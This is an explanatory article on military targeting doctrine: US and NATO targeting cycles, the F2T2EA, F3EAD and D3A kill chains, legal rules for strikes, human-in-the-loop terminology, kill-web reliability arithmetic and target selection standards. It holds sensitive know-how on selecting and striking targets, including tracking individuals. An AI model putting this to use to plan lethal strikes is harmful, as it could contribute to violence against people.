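# Military targeting doctrine and the roles of humans and machines in decisions to strike

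## What targeting means in military doctrine

Targeting is the process armed forces use to choose what to act against, rank the choices, and match each one with a suitable means. The attack is a small part of it. Beforehand, staff officers study how the enemy works, propose targets, check the intelligence behind them and ask a commander for approval. Afterwards, analysts estimate what the attack did. The US Army divides the work into four functions (decide, detect, deliver and assess, or D3A). A joint force, which combines two or more services, follows a six-phase cycle. Software already handles many parts of the process, which raises the question of what people must still decide and check themselves.

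The central American text on targeting is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. It defines targeting as "the process of selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them", based on what the operation needs and what the force can do. It defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that the force is considering for attack or some other action. A thing matters only for what it does for the enemy, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* includes as a basic tenet that nothing becomes an important target merely by existing. Because a target is only under consideration, calling a building one does not authorise anyone to attack it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) states that the label does not make an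 attack lawful.

Targets come in five types: facilities, individuals, virtual entities (such as programs or data), equipment and organizations. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) reserves the "individual" type for people who give the enemy something unique or critical, and counts an ordinary soldier as part of a unit. The Army's example of an organization is a front company that ships lethal aid for a terrorist network.

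Allies do not fully agree on what counts as a target. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or nonlethal capability, including one meant to change attitudes. The United States considers this too broad and, in a formal reservation, kept the right to use its own definition in coalition operations. Germany objected that the 2021 text was too narrow, because it read the text as limiting targets to an adversary's entities. It holds that a target may be any actor in the commander's plan. The difference matters most for persuasion, because the person a force wants to influence may not be an enemy.

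Much of targeting involves no weapons. The Air Force gives the example of a commander who wants to hide force movements from an enemy that receives satellite images. In wartime, aircraft could destroy the ground stations that receive the images. Before a war, diplomats could persuade a third country not to sell the images, or the government could buy up the satellite's bandwidth. The Joint Chiefs also count seizing a network's funds and talking to the moderate leaders of a hostile group as targeting. NATO notes that even a nonlethal action, such as an information campaign, can set off riots in which people die.

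The Joint Chiefs set out four principles:

- Targeting is focused, so every target has to contribute to the commander's objectives.
- It is effects-based: planners start from the change they want in the enemy's condition or behaviour, then look for a means, and destruction is only one of the candidates.
- It is interdisciplinary, because no single specialty has all the knowledge it takes.
- It is systematic. Staffs analyse, rank and assign in a repeatable order, and go round again if the effect does not appear.

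One example is an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003, where a task force wanted to deny its enemies a refuge. Intelligence staff followed one target through intercepted signals, human sources and imagery, while other teams used radio broadcasts and posters to keep civilians away. On the night of 16 September an AC-130 gunship attacked, killing eight of the enemy by the military's estimate. Teams then brought in aid and medical help. The remaining fighters split into groups of two to five, and the staff used this response to judge the result. The account comes from officers writing in an artillery magazine and includes no independent count of the dead.

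### Doctrine and its order of precedence

Doctrine is a military's officially approved account of how to do its work. The Air Force describes it as the "fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions". Doctrine is authoritative, but it is less binding than law. The Joint Chiefs direct commanders to follow joint doctrine "except when, in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise", but no commander may make such exceptions to the law of war. Doctrine shows how a staff is supposed to work, but it cannot show what a particular staff did in a given operation.

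When a joint publication conflicts with a single service's publication, the joint text normally prevails. The services adapt the joint process to their own scale. The Army acknowledges that its units usually lack the people and equipment to meet the full joint standard for target research. The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force share one manual for targets that turn up during operations, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). It carries four publication numbers, and its distribution is restricted.

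NATO doctrine applies when allies fight together. American commanders in a coalition follow the NATO procedures that the United States has ratified. They follow other allied procedures where these apply and are consistent with US law and doctrine. In one of its ten reservations to the 2021 NATO text, the United States declines to have a gender adviser review targets before approval.

The wording also changes between editions. The Joint Staff schedules a revision of each joint publication within five years of signature, so the 2018 definitions come from one edition in a series.

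### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Doctrine divides targeting into two categories by timing. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that a force identifies too late, or does not select in time, to include in a plan, and it usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. The names date from 2007, when a revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced "planned" and "immediate" targeting with "deliberate" and "dynamic".

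Each category has two types of target. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Type | What the staff knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Scheduled | What and where the target is, and when to act | A railway bridge that aircraft will attack at 02:00 on Tuesday |
| Deliberate | On-call | That the target exists, but not when it will come within reach | A mobile missile launcher; the plan is ready and waits for someone to find it |
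| Dynamic | Unplanned | That the target exists, though the current plan has no action against it | A fuel depot that ranked too low to attack this week, until enemy tankers start filling up there |
| Dynamic | Unanticipated | Nothing, until it appears | An artillery battery in a wood where intelligence expected none |

The Army still uses the word "unplanned" for the third type. The Joint Chiefs changed it to "unscheduled" in 2018.

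The Air Force calls it a mistake to read "deliberate" as "fixed" and "dynamic" as "mobile". Planners can schedule attacks on many moving targets, and a bridge can become an urgent target overnight if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected. For the on-call type, staffs plan the action deliberately and then normally carry it out by the dynamic procedure.

In practice, the two categories differ in how long the work can take. Research on a target may take weeks or months at a joint headquarters but, according to the Army, minutes or hours in a tactical unit. The Joint Chiefs require the same general standard of diligence for both categories, but they accept that planners may have less detailed information about a dynamic target when it is attacked, as long as that information meets the operational and legal requirements for acting.

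Some uses of force fall outside both categories. NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, so an infantry squad can return fire without waiting for a targeting board.

### Who takes part

Targeting is a function of command. The joint force commander sets the objectives and priorities, and either approves the ranked list of targets for the coming period or delegates that approval. Army commanders are "the final approval authority on targeting activities and acceptable levels of risk", though they too can delegate. The Secretary of Defense or the President must review "sensitive" targets, such as those where the planned action risks heavy civilian harm or diplomatic damage.

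Most of the preparation falls to four groups of staff:

- Intelligence officers study the enemy, propose targets, direct the collection of information and keep the list of protected places.
- Operations officers run the current fight, maintain the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may use force) and manage the lists of approved targets.
- Fires officers coordinate artillery, aircraft, missiles and other means of attack. In an Army division the senior artillery commander oversees the target lists and chairs the working group that prepares them.
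- Military lawyers, whose title is staff judge advocate, review the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them. They advise, and the commander decides.

Many others contribute to targeting. For example, the Army's weather officer briefs on space weather because it can shift where a GPS-guided munition lands.

In a joint force, these people usually meet in a joint targeting coordination board. The board deals only with future operations, and the operations staff normally handles changes in priorities on the day. A dynamic target is therefore likely to be considered by fewer people, and for less time, than a deliberate one.

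### Vetting, validation and the target lists

A proposed target must pass two checks, vetting and validation, before it is approved. In vetting, analysts, often from national agencies outside the command, assess whether the intelligence is right. They review whether the target is what the proposal claims, where it is, what it does for the enemy, and what intelligence the force would lose by destroying it. Validation determines whether the target fits the commander's objectives and guidance, and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

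The Army states that vetting does not assess legal compliance, so a target can pass vetting on perfect intelligence and still be unlawful to attack. Keeping the legal check separate makes sense because it requires more information. If analysts believe a warehouse holds rockets, for example, intelligence agencies are equipped to determine whether it does. Whether an attack would be lawful depends on that answer, but also on who is nearby, which weapon the force would use and how much the attack would gain. An analyst vetting the warehouse may know none of these other things. Vetting does gather information that the legal judgment will need, including concerns about collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects.

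Vetting is also a weaker requirement than the word suggests. In their 2018 text, the Joint Chiefs make it optional, for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or with mixed civilian and military use, on the ground that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Elsewhere in the same publication, however, they write as if every target had been vetted. An unfavourable result clarifies the risk but does not bind the commander, who still bears that risk. NATO dropped vetting from its 2021 doctrine, leaving it to each nation. In Army tactical units, vetting is an informal, internal check.

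Validation carries more weight than vetting. The Air Force treats validation as continuous until the force has dealt with the target or dropped it, and the Army calls for revisiting both checks when new intelligence arrives.

Validated targets go onto one of two lists. The joint target list holds targets with no restrictions on attacking them, and the restricted target list holds those with conditions, such as no attack in daylight or the use of only a certain weapon. A restriction may serve the force's own interests. The Joint Chiefs give the example of mobile-phone towers that the enemy uses but friendly forces also need. Before a target on either list can be attacked, someone must nominate it for a given period and the commander must approve it.

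The no-strike list names entities that are not targets, such as hospitals, schools, embassies of neutral countries and religious sites. International law protects many of them, while others are listed for policy reasons. Not every attack on a listed entity therefore breaks the law, as Germany stressed in a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), the previous edition of NATO's targeting doctrine. A listed entity can also lose its protection if the enemy puts it to military use, but under US doctrine the responsible commander has to request its removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it. Objects that are not on the list can still be protected, and an ordinary house is a civilian object even if it appears on no list.

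### The rules every strike must meet

The law of war, which many states call the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, has several general principles. Three of its rules matter most in targeting.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects as such. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school with troops inside can qualify, and may stop qualifying when they leave. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities.

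Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule does not specify how to weigh these two unlike things against each other.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that reduce civilian harm: checking that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that put civilians at less risk, and giving a warning before bombardment unless surprise is essential. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

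All three rules depend on the facts at the time of the attack, so a target approved a week earlier may no longer be lawful to strike. Rules of engagement may also forbid an attack that the law would allow.

Even allies disagree about how some of the rules apply. Under NATO's 2021 text, when there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States rejected that presumption in its reservations, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might require more certainty than combat permits. It also disagrees with the text about a hospital that houses an enemy command post and still treats patients. Under NATO's text, the hospital remains protected. The United States holds that military use ends the protected status, because otherwise an enemy could shield any headquarters by putting it in a working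 hospital. Under the American view, the harm to patients would still count in judging proportionality.

### Terms for the role of machines

The debate about machines in targeting uses several shorthand terms. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, no one approves the attacks or supervises the system. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. An *autonomous weapon system*, in US policy, is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

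Terms such as "human in the loop" describe control over the attack but give little information about the steps before it. A person may approve every strike and still depend on software to list possible targets, identify them and estimate civilian harm.

The Joint Chiefs class the automation of targeting as decision support. In 2018 they mainly meant databases, electronic target folders and programs that match weapons to targets, and they wanted more of this automation to make targeting faster and more consistent. They also warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". In their example, a system pulls weather data directly from another machine and passes it to someone planning an attack. That person may not know the data's weaknesses or whether any forecaster has looked at it, and may accept a risk based on an expired forecast.

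## The joint targeting cycle and the kill chains of four to seven steps

In the fifth phase of the joint targeting cycle, a force follows a shorter sequence for each target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or F2T2EA. Such a sequence, from finding a target to checking the result, is a kill chain. The Army's D3A covers the whole joint cycle, and special operations forces have their own chain for pursuing individuals. The schemes overlap but begin at different points, and a chain that begins with "find" leaves out the decisions about what to look for.

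### The six phases of the joint cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the phases in their 2018 edition (an April 2026 revision is not public). The phases have an order, but staffs can work on several at once and go back to earlier ones. In an invented example, a commander wants to keep an enemy tank corps from crossing a river for ten days.

Phase 1 is "commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent". The commander sets objectives based on strategic guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense and on the staff's analysis of the mission. The commander then issues guidance on which targets come first, what counts as adequate identification, what actions forces may take, and who else may validate targets or approve lists. The staff also chooses how it will measure success, such as by the number of enemy tanks that reach the river. The Joint Chiefs call understanding this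 guidance the most important activity in joint targeting because it guides everything that follows.

In phase 2, target development and prioritization, analysts use the objectives and the available intelligence to produce a ranked list of targets. They work down from the enemy's capabilities to target systems, the components of each system, individual targets and the elements of each target. The corps's fuel supply is a system, its storage sites are a component, one depot is a target, and the depot's pumps are elements. The depot's importance depends on the rest of the system, so analysts estimate its "depth", the time between disrupting it and seeing a measurable effect on the system's output, and the reserves the enemy could use meanwhile. If the tank units already hold three weeks of fuel, destroying the depot will not stop them within ten days.

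Targets on a list can also depend on each other. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective, so that planners need a different set to get the same result. Phase 2 produces the joint integrated prioritized target list. A draft often holds more targets than the force can attack in the period, so the staff draws a cut line where it expects resources to run out. Because the line is an estimate, the force may never reach some targets above it and may attack some below it.

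In phase 3, capabilities analysis, the staff identifies each target's vulnerabilities and matches possible means to them. It then discards the means that are not feasible and estimates the effects of the rest, including harm to civilians. For the depot, the options might be bombing the pumps, cutting the electricity or disrupting the control software. An effective weapon may still be unfeasible, for instance because the force has no authority to use lethal means in the country where the target lies. The phase produces a set of options with an estimate for each. These estimates apply only to the particular weapon, target and conditions, and do not account for whether the aircraft or missile will survive long enough to reach the target.

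In phase 4, the commander's decision and force assignment, planners model the enemy's defences to estimate the probability that the weapon will reach its target. They may combine this with the probability of damage. They then assign units, munitions and sensors, and present the plan. The commander approves, rejects or modifies the draft target list, and the staff issues tasking orders to the units. The Joint Chiefs also describe the commander approving this list at the end of phase 2, so the phases are not strictly separate. If much time has passed since validation, intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns, such as the loss of a useful source.

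Phase 5, mission planning and force execution, begins when units receive their orders. They plan their missions in detail, and the staff checks whether each target still serves the objectives, whether its reported location is accurate and how the attack would affect other friendly operations. The force then carries out the attack and reports on it.

Combat assessment, phase 6, depends on information from every earlier phase: the measures of success, the target description, the predicted effects, the orders and the mission reports. Analysts use these to estimate the damage to the target, the performance of the munitions and the harm to civilians, and to recommend whether to attack again. In the example, pictures of a burning depot would not be enough to show success, because the commander's objective concerned tanks at a river.

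Some texts use older names for the first and last phases. The Joint Targeting School's student guide (2017) lists phase 1 as "End State and Commander's Objectives" and phase 6 as "Targeting Assessment". NATO's cycle also has six phases, in the same order and under similar names.

### F2T2EA inside phase 5

The chain in joint doctrine has these steps:

1. *Find.* A sensor detects something that might be a target. The staff decides whether to pursue it now, pass it to deliberate targeting, keep looking or discard it.
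2. *Fix.* Sensors confirm what the object is and where it is, and the staff estimates how long it will remain vulnerable.
3. *Track.* Sensors follow the object, and the staff updates the time available.
4. *Target.* The staff validates the target, resolves any restrictions, chooses a means of attack and obtains a decision to use it.
5. *Engage.* The order goes to the unit that will attack, which has to receive and understand it, and the unit acts.
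6. *Assess.* Observers make a first estimate of the result. The fuller assessment follows in phase 6.

The fourth step is "target", used as a verb, and it includes most of the work that a staff would otherwise do in phases 2 to 4. If planners scheduled a strike on a bridge days ago, the steps mainly confirm earlier decisions, but if an unexpected missile launcher appears, the staff has to validate the target, select a weapon and estimate civilian harm before the launcher drives away. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the target step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. They say that the find, fix, track and assess steps rely heavily on sensors, while target and engage require more labour, forces and decision-making.

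The steps also overlap. Tracking continues until someone has determined the attack's effect. If sensors lose the target, the force usually has to fix it again and may have to find it again. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes perform the whole sequence alone, with what the Joint Chiefs call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

F2T2EA grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), he told a symposium in October 1996 that within the first 25 years of the 21st century forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" across the Earth's surface. The remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and people later added "engage" and "assess". Joint doctrine now uses the sequence for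 all the services, mainly for dynamic targeting.

### F3EAD and the search for individuals

Special operations forces use a different chain for insurgents and other people whom a commander particularly wants to capture, kill or influence. Its steps are find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate, or F3EAD. The U.S. Army considers it especially suited to counterinsurgency, where the enemy hides among civilians, but also recommends it to ordinary ground commanders.

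Finding a person may take days or weeks. Analysts map the person's network and record where he sleeps, which routes he takes and whom he visits. One source is rarely enough, because intercepted signals can locate a phone without showing who holds it, and an airborne camera can follow a man without identifying him. Fixing him means predicting where he will be and when. A unit then "finishes" with a raid, an ambush or some other action, which can be nonlethal. It seldom has time for an elaborate plan, so it adapts a drill it has rehearsed.

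The exploit and analyze steps are often the main effort. Soldiers search the site and question detainees, analysts examine the phones and papers, and the unit sends the results to anyone who could use them. One raid may supply the starting point for the next, so the Army normally prefers capture to killing. It also warns that networks can survive the loss of several members, and that leading a cell may not be a good enough reason to target someone. Analysts should first ask how much the loss would weaken the cell and how soon the person would be replaced.

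General Stanley McChrystal's special operations task force in Iraq used a five-step version of the chain, F3EA, which ended with "analyze". NATO's chain for execution, F2T2E2A, has seven steps because it places "exploit" between "engage" and "assess".

American texts differ on how F3EAD relates to the other chains. The Joint Chiefs call it a subset of F2T2EA, which is hard to take literally because F2T2EA has no separate steps for searching a site, analysing what is found and sharing it. The Army treats F3EAD as a technique that units can use within D3A and begin during any of D3A's functions.

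### How the schemes line up

The U.S. Army's *The Targeting Process* (2010) matches the joint phases to D3A, and the Army's 2023 manual matches both kill chains to D3A. The table combines the two mappings.

| D3A | Joint targeting cycle | F2T2EA | F3EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Phases 1 to 4 | No step of its own; relies on guidance from phases 1 to 4 | No step of its own; the Army puts "decide" before "find" |
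| Detect | Phase 5 | Find, fix, track | Find, fix |
| Deliver | Phase 5 | Target, engage | Finish |
| Assess | Phase 6, after a first look in phase 5 | Assess | Exploit, analyze, disseminate |
| *Main users* | Joint headquarters and the components under them | All services in joint operations | Special operations forces, and ground units in counterinsurgency |
| *Main use* | Planning and running a whole campaign's targeting | Targets that appear or change during operations | Individuals and their networks |

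The match is approximate. "Target" is matched with "deliver" because it comes immediately before the attack, but it includes validating the target and choosing a weapon, which would fall under "decide" in D3A for a planned target. D3A is mainly an Army method, though the Joint Targeting School lists it under the contributions of both the land and maritime components. The air component's contribution centres on the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft.

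### Why D3A starts with a decision

In D3A, a force decides which targets are worth looking for before it sends out sensors, because it has too few sensors and weapons for all the possible targets. The Army noted in 2010 that many intelligence systems can follow the general situation, look for targets or check damage, but may not be able to do all of these at once. The decide function produces a ranked list of wanted targets, criteria for accepting a report as a target and guidance on how to attack.

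F2T2EA depends on the same prior decisions. The inputs to its "find" step include priorities and guidance for dynamic targeting, and plans that direct sensors to particular areas. The chain starts with finding only because people have already made these decisions in phases 1 to 4 of the joint cycle. They choose the categories of target much earlier than step four, when the staff considers a particular attack, but a diagram of the chain alone can suggest that judgment first enters at that step.

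"Decide" in D3A means setting target priorities and how to attack those targets, not making the decision to fire. A commander may decide on Monday that rocket launchers are the top priority and that artillery should attack them on sight. On Thursday someone still has to determine that a particular vehicle is a launcher and that attacking it there and then is lawful.

The Army has included the method in four manuals, dated May 1996, November 2010, May 2015 and August 2023. The sequence used to end with "deliver". *FODA*, written in 2026 by the Army officers LaFitte, Rader and Delima, dates the formal addition of "assess" to almost 30 years earlier, which fits the 1996 manual. Artillery officers were already using the four-part name in print at the start of 1996. Adding "assess" made the sequence a loop, because the results of one attack could change the next decision.

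The four functions have stayed the same since then, but the Army's description of them has changed. In 2010 the Army noted that all the services share four procedures: deciding in advance what to target, locating it, attacking it and assessing the results. It called "decide" the most important function and defined it as deciding "which targets to engage". Its 2023 definition is about "what, when, where, and how to employ capabilities against targets". Read literally, the newer wording moves the emphasis from choosing targets to choosing means.

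### Chains and webs

The word "chain" fits because an attack normally needs every step to work. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole sequence succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. If each of the six steps in F2T2EA had a 90% chance of success (an invented figure), the whole sequence would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Making one step perfect, for example by buying a weapon that never misses, would raise the total only to 59%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

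This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If the same bad weather caused every failure, the steps would all fail or succeed together, and the chain could work as often as 90% of the time. Listing fewer steps also does not make a method more reliable. Four functions at 90% each give a 66% chance of success, but a staff that writes "detect" in place of "find, fix, track" still has the same work to do.

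A force can also repeat a step that fails. If each step can be tried once more with the same chance of success, the probability of completing it rises to 99%, and that of completing the whole chain rises to about 94%. Repeating a step takes time, however, and a mobile target may be gone before the second attempt.

A kill web aims for a similar improvement without the wait. It is a network of sensors, headquarters and weapons from which the force can put together a path using whatever is available. When cloud blocks a drone's camera, a ground radar might take over the track, and when an artillery battery runs out of ammunition, the order might go to an aircraft. With *k* interchangeable options for each step, the probability of success becomes

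(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ

Having two options for each of six steps, each with a 90% chance of working, again gives about a 94% chance of success. Much of the gain comes from the connections between the paths. Two complete chains that could not exchange anything would give only 78%, because a failed sensor in one and a failed weapon in the other would stop both.

These figures overstate the web's reliability in two ways. First, the alternatives may share a weakness. If every path relies on the same satellite link for one of the steps, and that link works 90% of the time, the total falls from 94% to about 86%. An enemy that knows about the link will attack it.

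Second, more paths to an attack create more opportunities for a mistaken one. Suppose that two sensors each detect a real launcher 90% of the time and mistake a civilian lorry for one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the force acts on a report from either sensor, it misses only 1% of launchers but misidentifies almost 10% of lorries. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses 19% of launchers but misidentifies only 0.25% of lorries. Adding a second sensor can therefore make attacks either more frequent or more accurate, depending on how the force combines the reports.

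### The proposal to replace D3A

LaFitte and colleagues argue that D3A has "shaped and stagnated Army leaders' thought processes for decades". The three are a lieutenant colonel who commands an artillery battalion and two warrant officers who specialise in targeting and intelligence, and all have coached units at an Army training centre.

They have two main complaints. The first is that D3A helps a staff match weapons to targets but gives little help in choosing the targets. Staffs fill in the required products as if completing a checklist, and fall back on habits and sayings such as "Tanks kill tanks". The second is that D3A has only one feedback loop, from "assess" back to "decide", which units typically complete once every 24 hours. The officers compare this to a thermostat that checks the temperature once a day. They report that units in recent exercises have added meetings, such as a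 "target refinement board", to make up for the missing feedback.

Their replacement is FODA: frame, orient, decide and assess. Framing means identifying what the targeting is meant to achieve and which variables affect it, including both sides' vulnerabilities, their relative strength and the moments when the enemy is exposed. Orienting means refining the objective as data on those variables arrive. The decide step covers execution as well as the choice of sensors, weapons and means of assessment, so "detect" and "deliver" are no longer separate steps. Assessment can feed back into any of the other three steps, and orientation into framing.

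The loops run at different speeds. Staff on the current operations floor would compare results with objectives during the fight and adjust the sensors and weapons. They would leave the underlying assumptions to the planners except in extreme circumstances. LaFitte and colleagues want this restraint to prevent "whack-a-mole targeting", in which a staff chases each new target as it appears.

The Army's wording partly supports the complaint about choosing targets, since the 2023 definition of "decide" concentrates on means. But the 2010 definition was about which targets to engage, and the Army at that time had staffs study the enemy's likely plans and rank targets by their importance to those plans. The current manual also begins with an analysis of the enemy, the terrain and the civilian surroundings. A unit that skips this work is not following D3A, and could skip the framing in FODA just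 as easily.

The complaint about speed is likewise mostly about practice. The Army describes D3A as "flexible, simple, repeatable" and says it is not meant to be rigidly sequential. The 24-hour rhythm probably also comes from the air tasking cycle, which a new Army method would not change. Army staffs time much of their targeting to that cycle because they need aircraft and sensors that other headquarters control.

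FODA has no test results, and LaFitte and colleagues state that nobody has yet tried it in the field. They suggest that a statistical model could predict a unit's targeting effectiveness from how well the unit understands each variable, but they acknowledge that no data exist to test the model. They call it logistic regression, although the formula they print, a weighted sum of the variables, is that of ordinary linear regression. The outcome it would predict is a subjective rating. They also cite research in which simple formulas predicted as well as complex ones, which is a reason to consider the same variables every time but not evidence for FODA's particular variables.

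The case for keeping D3A is that it works well for planning. In *The Targeting Process*, a 2011 article drawing on the war in Afghanistan, Gomez called D3A "a great planning tool" but said it lacked the agility for targets at short notice. He considered F3EAD good for execution but too shallow for planning. The Army's 2023 manual makes a similar division, keeping D3A as the standard method for its staffs and offering F2T2EA and F3EAD as alternatives for dynamic targets and for individuals. Gomez also complained that weak assessment had led units to strike some targets again unnecessarily, putting crews at risk. He gave no count of these strikes, but his complaint suggests that the problem with feedback is at least 15 years old.

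## Decide: setting priorities and criteria before any target is found

In the decide function, a commander and staff settle which enemy capabilities to attack first, how good a report must be before anyone acts on it, how to attack, and which units will find each target, strike it and check the result. They record these decisions in five documents, and during the fight soldiers or software can apply many of the decisions without going back to the commander. A mistake in the documents, or in the data behind them, can also pass through the later steps without going back to the commander. This appears to have happened in February 2026, when an American missile struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

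### What the staff starts from

The work begins with the commander's guidance, which the U.S. Army says should be clear to every part of the staff and focus on the enemy capabilities that could interfere with friendly objectives. The staff combines this guidance with intelligence preparation of the battlefield, a study of how the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian surroundings will affect the operation. The intelligence officer leads the study, which produces maps of obstacles, models of how the enemy usually fights and sketches of where enemy units would probably be under each plan they might follow.

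The intelligence staff uses this study to draft a list of high-value targets, the things the enemy commander needs to complete a mission. A high-payoff target is one whose loss would significantly help the friendly plan. Not every high-value target qualifies. An enemy who intends to cross a river needs bridging equipment, but destroying it early gains nothing if the friendly plan is to let the enemy cross and then attack them on the near bank. Staffs find out which high-value targets are also high-payoff targets by war-gaming, in which officers play through the friendly plan against the enemy's likely responses.

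The same fictional case illustrates the rest of the process. A division has to cross a river in two days. The enemy has a battery of four truck-mounted rocket launchers that could hit the crossing site. The launchers hide in woods, drive out to a clearing, fire and move on. In its terrain study, the staff finds only five clearings that are within range of the crossing and have a road the trucks can use. In its study of civilian surroundings, it finds a village next to one of these clearings, with a sawmill whose lorries are about the size of the launchers. In the war game the division loses its bridge whenever the battery survives, so the staff proposes the battery as a high-payoff target.

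### The five products

The Army's manual names five products of the decide function. The commander approves all of them, including the collection matrix as part of the wider collection plan. A working group of staff officers does most of the drafting, and a more senior board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, reviews the results. The entries for the battery are invented, except for the two location errors, which come from the manual.

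| Product | Question it answers | Who drafts it | Entry for the rocket battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-payoff target list | What should the force attack first? | Targeting working group | Second priority, after air defences, until the division is across |
| Target selection standards | When is a report good enough to act on? | Fire support staff with intelligence staff | Location error of up to 150 m for cannon artillery or 1 km for attack aircraft; report no more than 30 minutes old |
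| Attack guidance matrix | When and how should the force attack, and to what effect? | Targeting working group | On detection; cannon artillery, or attack helicopters as the alternative; disable at least three launchers; no shelling within 500 m of the village |
| Information collection synchronization matrix | Which sensors should watch which places, and when? | Collection management team | A drone over the five clearings, from dusk until the crossing ends |
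| Targeting synchronization matrix | Which unit finds, attacks and checks each target? | Targeting working group | The artillery brigade's radar finds it, the brigade's guns attack, and a drone unit checks |

The staff ranks targets on the high-payoff target list separately for each phase of an operation. It considers each target's importance, when the target is likely to appear, whether the available sensors can find and locate it, and whether any weapon can reach it and produce the desired effect. The Army warns against long lists because too many priorities spread sensors and weapons thinly. If the working group's proposal departs from the commander's guidance, the group must note the conflict on the draft.

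An entry on the list can be a whole category of target. The manual's sample list ranks air defences first and then fire support, which includes the entry "heavy multiple rocket launcher". In Army units, validating a target means that the commander approves it for this list or for a target worksheet. A commander can therefore approve launchers as a kind of target and leave each vehicle to be identified later.

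The attack guidance matrix turns priorities into instructions. Each target gets one of three timings: "planned", to be attacked at a set time; "as acquired", to be attacked when a sensor finds it; or "immediate", which takes precedence over almost everything else and can divert weapons from an attack already under way. The Army wants staffs to keep "immediate" for the most critical targets, such as chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and to state the desired effect in numbers, such as how many launchers to destroy or how long to suppress them. A remarks column lists exceptions, including limits on civilian harm and situations in which the force should not attack, for example if the enemy is withdrawing. According to the manual, staffs translate the commander's desired effects into default values in their automated systems.

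The targeting staff supplies the collection matrix with indicators that sensors could detect for each high-payoff target. For the battery, these might be fresh tyre tracks at the edge of a clearing or a truck carrying spare rockets. The collection team then assigns sensors to the places where the indicators are likely to appear.

In the targeting synchronization matrix, each row is a target and the columns name the units that will detect it, attack it and assess the result. The staff can compare rows to find where it has assigned the same drone to three tasks at once, and can spot any target that has a weapon assigned but nobody to check the damage.

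### Selection standards as rules

Under target selection standards, a report of enemy activity describes a *target* if it is accurate and recent enough. Otherwise, it describes a *suspected target*, which someone has to confirm before the force attacks.

Accuracy depends on the weapon. In the Army's published illustration, an enemy artillery battery might need a location error of no more than 150 metres for attack by cannon artillery, but 1 kilometre is enough for attack aircraft. An aircrew can search the area on arrival, whereas a shell goes to the coordinates that the gunners set. The limit on age depends on dwell time, the length of time a target is expected to stay in one place. If a report is older than the dwell time, the Army requires someone to verify it, however accurate it is and however reliable its source. In the running example, the battery's dwell time is 30 minutes, an invented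 figure. (A sample table elsewhere in the manual lists heavy rocket launchers at 100 metres and 30 minutes. Units write their own standards, and all these numbers are illustrations.)

The rule is short enough to write as a formula. Let *e* be a report's location error, *a* its age, *E* the largest error the chosen weapon can tolerate and *D* the dwell time. The report describes a target for that weapon if

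*e* ≤ *E* and *a* ≤ *D*

Four invented reports of the battery show how the rule works.

| Report | Location error | Age | For cannon artillery | For attack aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 m | 5 minutes | Target | Target |
| B | 600 m | 10 minutes | Suspected target | Target |
| C | 20 m | 3 hours | Suspected target | Suspected target |
| D | 120 m | 20 minutes | Target | Target |

A computer could apply this rule to thousands of reports a second, using limits on error and age that the staff proposed and the commander approved beforehand. In that sense, people have already made part of the decision about every report that arrives.

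Setting the numbers takes judgment, as report D shows. Suppose the battery stays in each clearing for exactly 30 minutes, and a sensor is equally likely to notice it at any moment of its stay. The chance that it is still there *a* minutes later is 1 − *a*/30. This is 83% for report A but only 33% for report D. Report D meets the standard, yet the launchers have probably gone. A stricter limit of ten minutes would keep the chance at 67% or better, but it would also send more reports back for confirmation while the battery gets away. The commander must decide how to weigh wasted or misdirected attacks against missed ones, and the arithmetic can only show the consequences of each choice.

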